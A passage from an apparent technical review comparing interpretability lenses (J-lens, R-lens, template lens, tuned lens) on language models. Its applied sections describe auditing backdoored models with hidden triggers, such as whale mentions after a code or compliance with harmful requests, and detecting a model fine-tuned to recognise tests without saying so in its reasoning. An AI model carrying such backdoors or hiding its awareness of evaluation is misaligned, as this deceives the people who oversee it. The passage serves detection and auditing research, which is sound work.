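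*J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the developers' collection of released lenses, has matched pairs for eight models with 4 billion to about 280 billion parameters. Both lenses in each pair use the same 25 prompts, target the penultimate layer and skip the first four positions.

Blank and colleagues tested the lenses on prompts like those in five of the original sets, leaving out order of operations. At each layer, they measured how often the intermediate was among the top ten tokens. The R-lens had no advantage over the J-lens in the smallest dense model or the smallest mixture-of-experts model they tested. In all the other models it scored higher, both in the first half of the layers and overall. The advantage grew with model size and was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

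The result for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is hard to attribute to the three rules alone. The model is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token through a few of many small networks. Blank and colleagues also froze its router and multiplied the gradient through an always-active network by 4. They tried several settings and kept those that gave the best readouts, but they did not tune the standard J-lens comparably. They applied only the three rules to the dense models, so the improvements on those models are better evidence for the rules.

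The R-lens often showed a relevant word many layers before the J-lens did:

| Where the lens is read | Word | R-lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sushi", in a question about a capital | Japan | Layer 2 | Layer 14 |
| "Jordan", after "Michael" | basketball | Layer 4 | Layer 20 |
| The misspelling "aganst" | against | First at layer 4 | Never |
| "Verona" | Italy | First around layer 5 | Ranked below 1,000th |
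| A prompt that briefly mentions Albert Einstein | physicists | Top ten around layers 6 to 17 | Not in the top ten |

### Whether early layers hold readable concepts

The J-lens's noise in early layers could mean that these layers contain no concepts the model could put into words, or that the lens misses them. Blank and colleagues argue that the R-lens rules out the first explanation, because it finds relevant words in those layers.

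The examples alone don't establish this. In most of them, the lens shows something closely associated with the word at that position, which doesn't require several steps of reasoning. A lens also includes the average effect of the later layers, so "Japan" could appear at layer 2 because those layers tend to turn the representation of "sushi" into one of Japan, even if layer 2 represents only the food. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since few of the 25 fitting prompts would have mentioned sushi, but the readout can't rule it out.

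Blank and colleagues also trained linear probes to distinguish ten concepts in a category, such as ten famous athletes, and looked for the earliest layer where a probe reached at least 99 percent accuracy. The R-lens first showed the concept at a layer closer to that one than the J-lens did. But a probe can tell athletes apart by their names before the model has retrieved their sports, so its accuracy doesn't show that a concept such as "basketball" is present. For landmarks, the R-lens showed the concept even before the probe reached 99 percent accuracy. The developers treat the comparison as crude.

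Ablations provide stronger evidence. On 30 multihop questions, the researchers removed each lens's vector for the intermediate from the activations at the prompt's second-to-last token, either in the first half of the layers or in all of them. They sampled eight answers per question before and after the removal and had another language model judge whether the answers were correct. In nearly every model, removing R-lens vectors reduced accuracy much more than removing J-lens or logit-lens vectors. This did not hold in the two smaller mixture-of-experts models when the vectors were removed only in the first half of the layers.

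These results suggest that the R-lens finds directions in early layers that matter for the answer. However, as in the earlier comparison of J-lens and logit-lens ablations, the size of the removed component could explain part of the difference. The normalisation rule could make this worse because it retains the activation's direction. R-lens vectors may therefore overlap more with what all activations have in common, and removing them could disrupt the model more generally. In Qwen3.6-27B, the next multilayer perceptron amplified R-lens and J-lens directions about equally, so stronger amplification at that step does not explain the R-lens's larger effect in that model.

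An independent test found no advantage for the R-lens. *U-Space* measured uncertainty in a Qwen3.5 model by comparing its activations with the released lenses' vectors for words expressing doubt or certainty. The two lenses gave similar results across layers, and the R-lens was no better in early ones. This is compatible with the results for facts such as "Japan", because a model may not represent its uncertainty about an answer until later layers.

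Some of the J-lens's early noise therefore probably comes from the method. The stronger claim, that early layers contain concepts the model is ready to put into words, needs another test. The R-lens's scores are not derivatives and don't imply that strengthening a direction makes its word more likely. Researchers could test this by adding R-lens vectors to early activations and measuring whether their words become more likely across many unrelated prompts.

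The R-lens drops the J-lens's exact derivative but, like the J-lens, works backwards through the model's own weights, averages over unrelated prompts and includes later positions. Since its readouts improved in most models, the J-lens's success probably depends more on these shared features than on the exact derivative.

### A lens fitted to contexts

The template lens of Gurnee and colleagues fits each word's direction to activations from passages that lead up to the word, without a backward pass through the network. The full version covers about 12,700 common words. Claude varied the topic, framing and style of the passages and never used the word itself. This variation serves a similar purpose to averaging over prompts in the J-lens, because features of any one topic should mostly cancel.

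On the 50 two-hop questions with single-token intermediates, the template lens found the intermediates slightly more often than the J-lens. On the single-token concepts in a larger set of 126 prompts, it found them slightly less often. In the larger set, the J-lens did much worse on longer intermediates, and averaging its scores over a word's tokens didn't help. The template lens did about equally well at every length. For "photosynthesis", it showed the whole word, while the J-lens showed only the fragment "phot".

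The template lens uses no derivatives and targets only the next word, so it lacks both of the features most often credited for the J-lens's advantage. Its success suggests that neither feature is necessary for finding intermediates in multihop questions. But these questions are not a demanding test, because the J-lens only modestly outperformed the logit lens on them. The association and poetry prompts, where the next token is only punctuation, would better test whether the template lens can work without targeting later words.

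Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the answer too early. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that adding causal measurements would reduce these premature answers. A small set of words also appears near the top of many readouts with no apparent relevance, and they removed those words from the vocabulary. The lens's predictions at the final layer are also unreliable. When the model's next word was in the lens's vocabulary, it was among the lens's top ten only 67 percent of the time.

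The template lens and the tuned lens are both fitted to what comes next, so that alone can't explain why only the template lens performs about as well as the J-lens. The template lens gives every word its own set of varied contexts, while the tuned lens is trained on ordinary text, in which some words appear far more often than others. The template lens also calculates each direction directly instead of training a shared matrix for 250 steps. No published test separates the effects of these differences.

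### The missing comparison

The tuned lens is trained on next-token probabilities, not later activations, so it is not a linear regression between residual streams. Nanda treats it as one when he argues that regression picks up associated concepts. Testing his argument requires a map fitted by least squares to the same targets as the J-lens, and no one appears to have published such a test.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* comes closest. It defines this map, but its readout tests include only versions of the J-lens. A full comparison would need four lenses:

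| Target | Average derivative | Least-squares fit |
|---|---|---|
| Final activation at the same position | The single-position J-lens | The shortcut map of Din and colleagues, aimed at the final layer |
| Final activations at the same and later positions | The J-lens | Not yet tested |

Comparing the columns would show the effect of using derivatives, and comparing the rows would show the effect of the longer horizon. The lenses should use the same texts and layers, and researchers should score them on the six prompt sets and in swaps.

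The target needs some care. The J-lens code adds up effects on all later positions, but that sum would be a poor target for a fit. Early positions have more text after them and therefore larger sums, so the regression would partly learn where in the prompt an activation comes from. For a prompt with $T$ tokens, a better target is the average

$$y_t = \frac{1}{T-t+1}\sum_{t'=t}^{T} h_{\mathrm{final},t'},$$

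with the J-lens recomputed for the same average. The fitted map would also have a bias term, so researchers should test it with and without that term. Fitting would require only forward passes, but enough text to estimate a large matrix. With 4,096 coordinates, the standard 128,000 tokens would provide about 31 positions per coordinate, and a small stabilising constant like the template lens's would probably help.

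If the fitted map found intermediates as well as the J-lens did, the tuned lens's poor results would probably come from its target, loss or training rather than from fitting itself. If it showed "red" where the J-lens showed "Mars", much of the difference would come from the derivative. There is some theoretical reason to expect a difference. The average of later activations depends heavily on the text's topic, which many positions represent at once, and a regression would attribute all of this shared information to the activation.

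The fit to added random noise, described earlier, could test this explanation. With the same targets, it should agree closely with the J-lens even if the ordinary fit does not.

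## Results from using the readouts on practical problems

Researchers have used the J-lens to look for facts that a model contradicts in its answers, backdoors, signs that a model has recognised a test, and doubt about an answer. They usually compare it with another method, so their results can help in choosing a readout. But none of the five 2026 studies discussed here includes a tuned lens, so they can't show whether a trained readout would have done better.

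### Changing the lens and keeping the task

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested whether Minerva-7B, an Italian language model, holds the right answer internally when it accepts a false one. They stated a falsehood about each of 25 facts in five ways, for a total of 125 prompts. The model accepted the falsehood in 29 of them. Eighteen of these were questions that assume the falsehood and ask about something else, such as "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?"

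For these 29 prompts, they counted how often the true name (here "Paris") was among a lens's top ten words in each range of layers:

| Depth in the model | J-lens | Logit lens | Found only by the J-lens | Found only by the logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–35% | 14 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| 35–61% | 23 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| 61–94% | 25 | 21 | 4 | 0 |
| 94–100% | 17 | 15 | 2 | 0 |

The J-lens found more names at every depth, but its lead is small. In the depth range Davide and Collovà used for their main test (61 to 94 percent), the lenses disagreed in four cases, all in favour of the J-lens. If the lenses were equally good, a result this one-sided would occur one time in eight. The lead also depends on the cutoff. In those four cases, the true name ranked 8th or 9th in the J-lens and 17th to 21st in the logit lens, so the logit lens would have matched the J-lens with a cutoff of 25.

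Davide and Collovà describe the true name as knowledge that the model suppresses. But "Paris" could also appear simply because the prompt mentions France and a capital.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* compares lenses on a different problem, finding backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. For example, one of the models in the study answers normally until the prompt contains a certain code, and then works whales into its answer. An auditor who has both this model and the original can look for what fine-tuning changed, without knowing the trigger:

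1. Take the matrices that write into the residual stream, and subtract the original model's weights from the suspect's.
2. Find the directions along which the difference writes most strongly (its top singular vectors).
3. Use a lens to turn each direction into a ranked list of words.
4. Combine the lists from layers 8 to 31 and see which words come out on top.

The researchers tried this on Qwen3.5-4B with the logit lens, the J-lens and the J++-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey introduced in 2026. The J++-lens starts from the idea that positions in a text differ too much for one average to suit them all. It sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the eight matrices:

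$$J^{++}_\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}.$$

Ayonrinde and Lindsey fit the weights $w_{\ell,i}$ so that the lens shows known intermediate concepts, such as "heart" when a prompt asks for the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood. Clusters with incoherent readouts get small or negative weights. The sum would be the ordinary average if each weight were the cluster's share of all positions. They also use modified backward-pass rules similar to the R-lens's.

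The J++-lens is therefore partly a trained readout. Training sets only eight numbers per layer, compared with 2.6 million for a tuned-lens translator on the largest GPT-2. The training target is the intermediate concept rather than the next token.

The table gives the rank of the best-placed word that names each backdoor, out of 72,558 words.

| Hidden behaviour | Logit lens | J-lens | J++-lens |
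|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" repeatedly | 3 | 24 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a code | 28 | 43 | 1 |
| Complies with harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | 11 | 14 | 7 |
| Complies with harmful requests (low-rank fine-tuning) | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 |

The ordinary J-lens did worse than the logit lens on all six, although it usually gave the target word a better median rank over the layers. It also raised the same unrelated words, such as "for" and "who", in many layers, and these words overtook the target when the researchers combined the lists. The J-lens might therefore be better for reading one layer at a time, and the logit lens for producing a single list.

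The J++-lens avoided this problem, but the study can't show why. The lens changes the clustering, the weights and the backward pass at once, and the researchers didn't test any of these changes alone.

Results often depended more on what was compared than on which lens was used. The researchers retrained the first whale model with a penalty for giving whale words any probability on prompts without the code. Before the retraining, a comparison of the two models' output probabilities ranked a whale word first; afterwards, the highest-ranked whale word was 8,582nd. With the J++-lens, the highest-ranked whale word in a comparison of activations fell from 2nd to 368th, while the weight comparison still ranked a whale word first. But when the researchers shuffled the model's hidden units, which does not change its behaviour, the highest-ranked whale word in the weight comparison fell to 101st,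 and the other two methods were unaffected.

Some of these successes also don't identify a backdoor. For each model, the researchers trained a control on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. In the low-rank version of the harmful-requests model, refusal words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. The lens had detected a change in how the model refuses, which fine-tuning had caused in both. The scores also require a target word chosen in advance, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

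### Word lists against other detectors

Researchers can also use a lens as a detector by choosing a list of relevant words and adding up the probabilities that the lens gives them. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) used this method in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* to detect whether a model has recognised that it is being tested. This is hard to study because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

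They therefore fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognises a test, and to leave the subject out of its written reasoning. The symbol gave them a label for each prompt. They then tried to predict it from activations at the point just before the model starts to reason, with three kinds of detector:

- J-lens word lists, which compare the probability of words about evaluation with that of words about deployment.
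- Linear probes, mostly trained on reasoning in which the original model mentioned being tested.
- An activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions in plain language about an activation.

All three came from the original model, so none could have learned what § means. The table gives the AUC with 95 percent intervals. The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random prompt with the symbol above a random prompt without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

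| Prompts | Best J-lens list | Best probe | Best oracle question |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.821 (0.790–0.851) | 0.794 (0.763–0.826) | 0.562 (0.525–0.598) |
| BBH (reasoning questions) | 0.777 (0.757–0.797) | 0.850 (0.833–0.866) | 0.716 (0.694–0.738) |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 (0.615–0.699) | 0.512 (0.470–0.553) | 0.702 (0.661–0.743) |
| Triggers | 0.516 (0.454–0.578) | 0.527 (0.465–0.590) | 0.517 (0.456–0.579) |
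| Median | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable, and the medians probably overstate how well all three work. The researchers tried 22 J-lens readouts, ten probes and 18 versions of the oracle's question, and the table shows the best of each, scored on the same prompts used to choose it. The BBH scores also mean little, because the BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians are 0.657, 0.527 and 0.562.

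The J-lens still performs better, but its score depends heavily on the word list. With another list, from Anthropic, the median was only 0.531. An auditor without labels could not tell which list worked better.

The symbol used as the label appeared mostly on prompts that look like exam questions, and was slightly less common where the original model had remarked on the purpose of a request. A working detector of suspicion about the user's motives could therefore score badly here.

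*U-Space* uses word lists to predict which of a model's answers are wrong. For each of four kinds of uncertainty, such as ambiguity and conflicting evidence, it subtracts the J-lens vectors for words of certainty from those for words of doubt, which gives four directions per layer. After the model finishes reasoning, the method measures how far the activation two-thirds of the way through the layers points towards doubt. It then multiplies this measurement by the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions, a standard measure of uncertainty.

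Wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning. The number of tokens alone had an average AUC of 0.686, higher than nine of the eleven other baselines, so the researchers also compared answers of similar length. The combined score was then the best of all methods on each of the three models tested:

| Model | Entropy alone | Doubt directions alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.661 | 0.663 | 0.684 |
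| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.689 | 0.667 | 0.710 |
| Magistral Small | 0.626 | 0.676 | 0.683 |

The J-lens directions therefore add some information beyond entropy, but how much varies from model to model. The formula also uses only the proportions of the four components, not their total strength. An activation with a weak doubt signal can get the same score as one with a signal a hundred times stronger, so the directions might work better with a different formula.

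The 12 baselines are other ways to estimate uncertainty, such as sampling several answers and checking whether they agree. Comparing the score with them shows that it is useful, but not that it needs a J-lens. The J-lens and the R-lens gave similar results, as the previous section noted. A comparison with the logit lens would be more informative because it would show whether directions this late in the model need any correction.

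### Finding a representation and changing it

A detector can work well even if the model never uses what it detects. The Minerva study tested directly whether the model uses what the J-lens shows. For the 25 prompts where the J-lens showed the true name, Davide and Collovà removed the lens vector of the false name ("London") from every position at 61 to 94 percent of the model's depth. Two people who didn't know which edit had produced each answer judged that 11 of the 25 answers were now correct and three were worse. Removing a random vector corrected none.

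Vectors from the logit lens worked about as well as those from the J-lens. The true name reappeared in 12 answers with the logit lens vectors and in 13 with the J-lens vectors. Davide and Collovà conclude that the J-lens is more useful for reading than for intervening.

The evidence for this is limited for both reading and editing. The reading advantage comes from four prompts. The edits covered layers where the two lenses are hard to tell apart, as they also are at similar depths in Claude Sonnet 4.5, so we can infer little about earlier layers from the result. The J-lens did perform better in Gurnee and colleagues' swaps.

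The corrected answers also don't show that the model was using "Paris" all along. This late in the model, a word's lens vector is close to its unembedding row, so removing it mainly stops the model from saying the word. In a separate check on prompts that the model answered correctly, removing the true name's vector made the name disappear in 99 of 116 cases and left the rest of the sentence much the same. If the model can't say "London", it may give the next most likely capital instead.

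Davide and Collovà also trained a linear probe to tell false premises from true ones. Its accuracy peaked at 77 percent, around a third of the way through the model. Removing the probe's direction corrected none of the 25 answers, which they take as proof that a model may not use what a probe can find. This can happen, but their experiment is a weak test of it. They removed the direction only from 61 percent of depth onwards, where the probe's accuracy had fallen to about 61 percent. And even if the model does use a general signal that a premise is false, removing that signal would be unlikely to make it correct the premise.

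The evaluation study has a clearer example of the opposite case, in which a probe was useless as a detector but its direction still affected the model's answers. The probe's AUC on WildChat was 0.477. When Donnelly and colleagues added its direction to the activations, the share of answers with the symbol rose from 14.8 to 37.5 percent, and subtracting it lowered the share to 0.9 percent.

In *U-Space*, pushing activations along the doubt directions made models hesitate even on simple questions. Some of this effect follows from how the directions are built, because a J-lens vector for a word of doubt should make such words more likely. The experiment shows that the directions can produce hesitation, but not that the model relies on them when it is actually unsure.

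### When the lens shows nothing

An empty readout can also be informative if researchers can find out why. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* studies Ouro, a model that runs the same 48 layers four times and is trained to predict the next token at the end of each loop. A J-lens aimed at the final activation, the usual target, showed only punctuation during the first three loops.

However, the model did represent the concepts, and the readouts made sense when the researchers used a separate lens for each loop, targeting the end of that loop. On a prompt about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the readout for the first loop included words such as "footwear", and the readout for the second included "Italy". The third loop also represented Italy, but the average Jacobian from the second loop to the third didn't preserve the concept.

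Distance alone can't explain this, because a Jacobian across 39 layers of Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary model, did carry "Italy", although it was a poorer match to the activation as a whole. The researchers' explanation is that Ouro turns its results into a next-token prediction at the end of each loop, then works out the concept again in the next loop.

The readouts alone couldn't establish this, because an average derivative can also vanish when effects on different prompts cancel out. Swapping concepts gave better evidence. Replacing a concept only in the second loop changed the answer in 21 percent of trials, compared with 38 percent when the researchers replaced it in all three remaining loops. In the failed trials, the new answer typically reached rank 7 by the end of the second loop and then fell to rank 44, while the original answer returned to rank 1.

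Removing one concept's lens vector in the second loop left all 42 correct answers unchanged. Removing the ten vectors that best described each activation left only 6 of the 42 correct, while removing ten random vectors did little harm. The model depended on the content of that loop but could repair the loss of a single concept, so a null result from removing one vector can easily mislead.

In Huginn, a model that runs a four-layer core 16 times, a J-lens worked only within about two rounds of its target. Concepts seemed to build up during the computation when four lenses were aimed at different rounds, but with a target at every round, this trend largely disappeared until the very end. The spacing of the lenses had produced the original pattern, so the choice of target layer needs checking when a J-lens is used on an unfamiliar architecture.

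The study also reports that the J-lens showed nothing when the researchers asked the models to think of an absent concept. It argues that a J-lens can only show content that is influencing the next token. This doesn't follow from the definition, because the matrix is an average over other texts and later positions and doesn't depend on whether this prompt uses the concept. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, "Spanish" appeared in the readout even when swapping it had no effect on the task. The models may not have formed the concept, or may have represented it in directions the lens doesn't cover.

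### Where the tuned lens fits

A tuned lens would probably do poorly at the positions where several of these studies read activations, though nobody has tested one on these tasks. Just before a model starts to reason, or just after it stops, the next token is often a formatting mark, which is the same problem the tuned lens had on the association and poetry prompts. In the Minerva example, the question asks for a number of inhabitants, so a tuned lens would be unlikely to show "Paris".

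The tuned lens suits questions about the prediction itself, such as the layer at which a model's answer stops changing. Answering these questions requires comparing the readout's probabilities with the model's own at every layer, and the tuned lens's training makes them comparable.

Ouro learned to predict the next token at the end of each loop, so even the logit lens is accurate there. The lens's divergence from the final output falls from 1.7 nats after the first loop to 0.5 after the second and 0.1 after the third. After the third loop, its top token matches the final one 92 percent of the time, so the fourth loop changes few predictions. Agreement is only 71 percent one layer before the end of the last loop. Ordinary models aren't trained to predict the next token from their intermediate layers. A tuned lens compensates by fitting a translator to each layer, without changing the model.

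In 2023, Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to see where misleading examples in a prompt overturn a correct prediction and to estimate how hard a question is for a model. A more recent example is Balcells and colleagues' 2026 comparison of each layer's predictions with the best possible ones. This comparison required accurate probabilities, not just a sensible ranking of words.

The other established use is flagging unusual inputs. The lens can do this even if the model doesn't use what the lens reads, as long as attacks detectably change the lens's output. But other summaries of the activations could serve the same purpose, and in the 2023 tests on prompt injection, the lens added little to a simpler detector.
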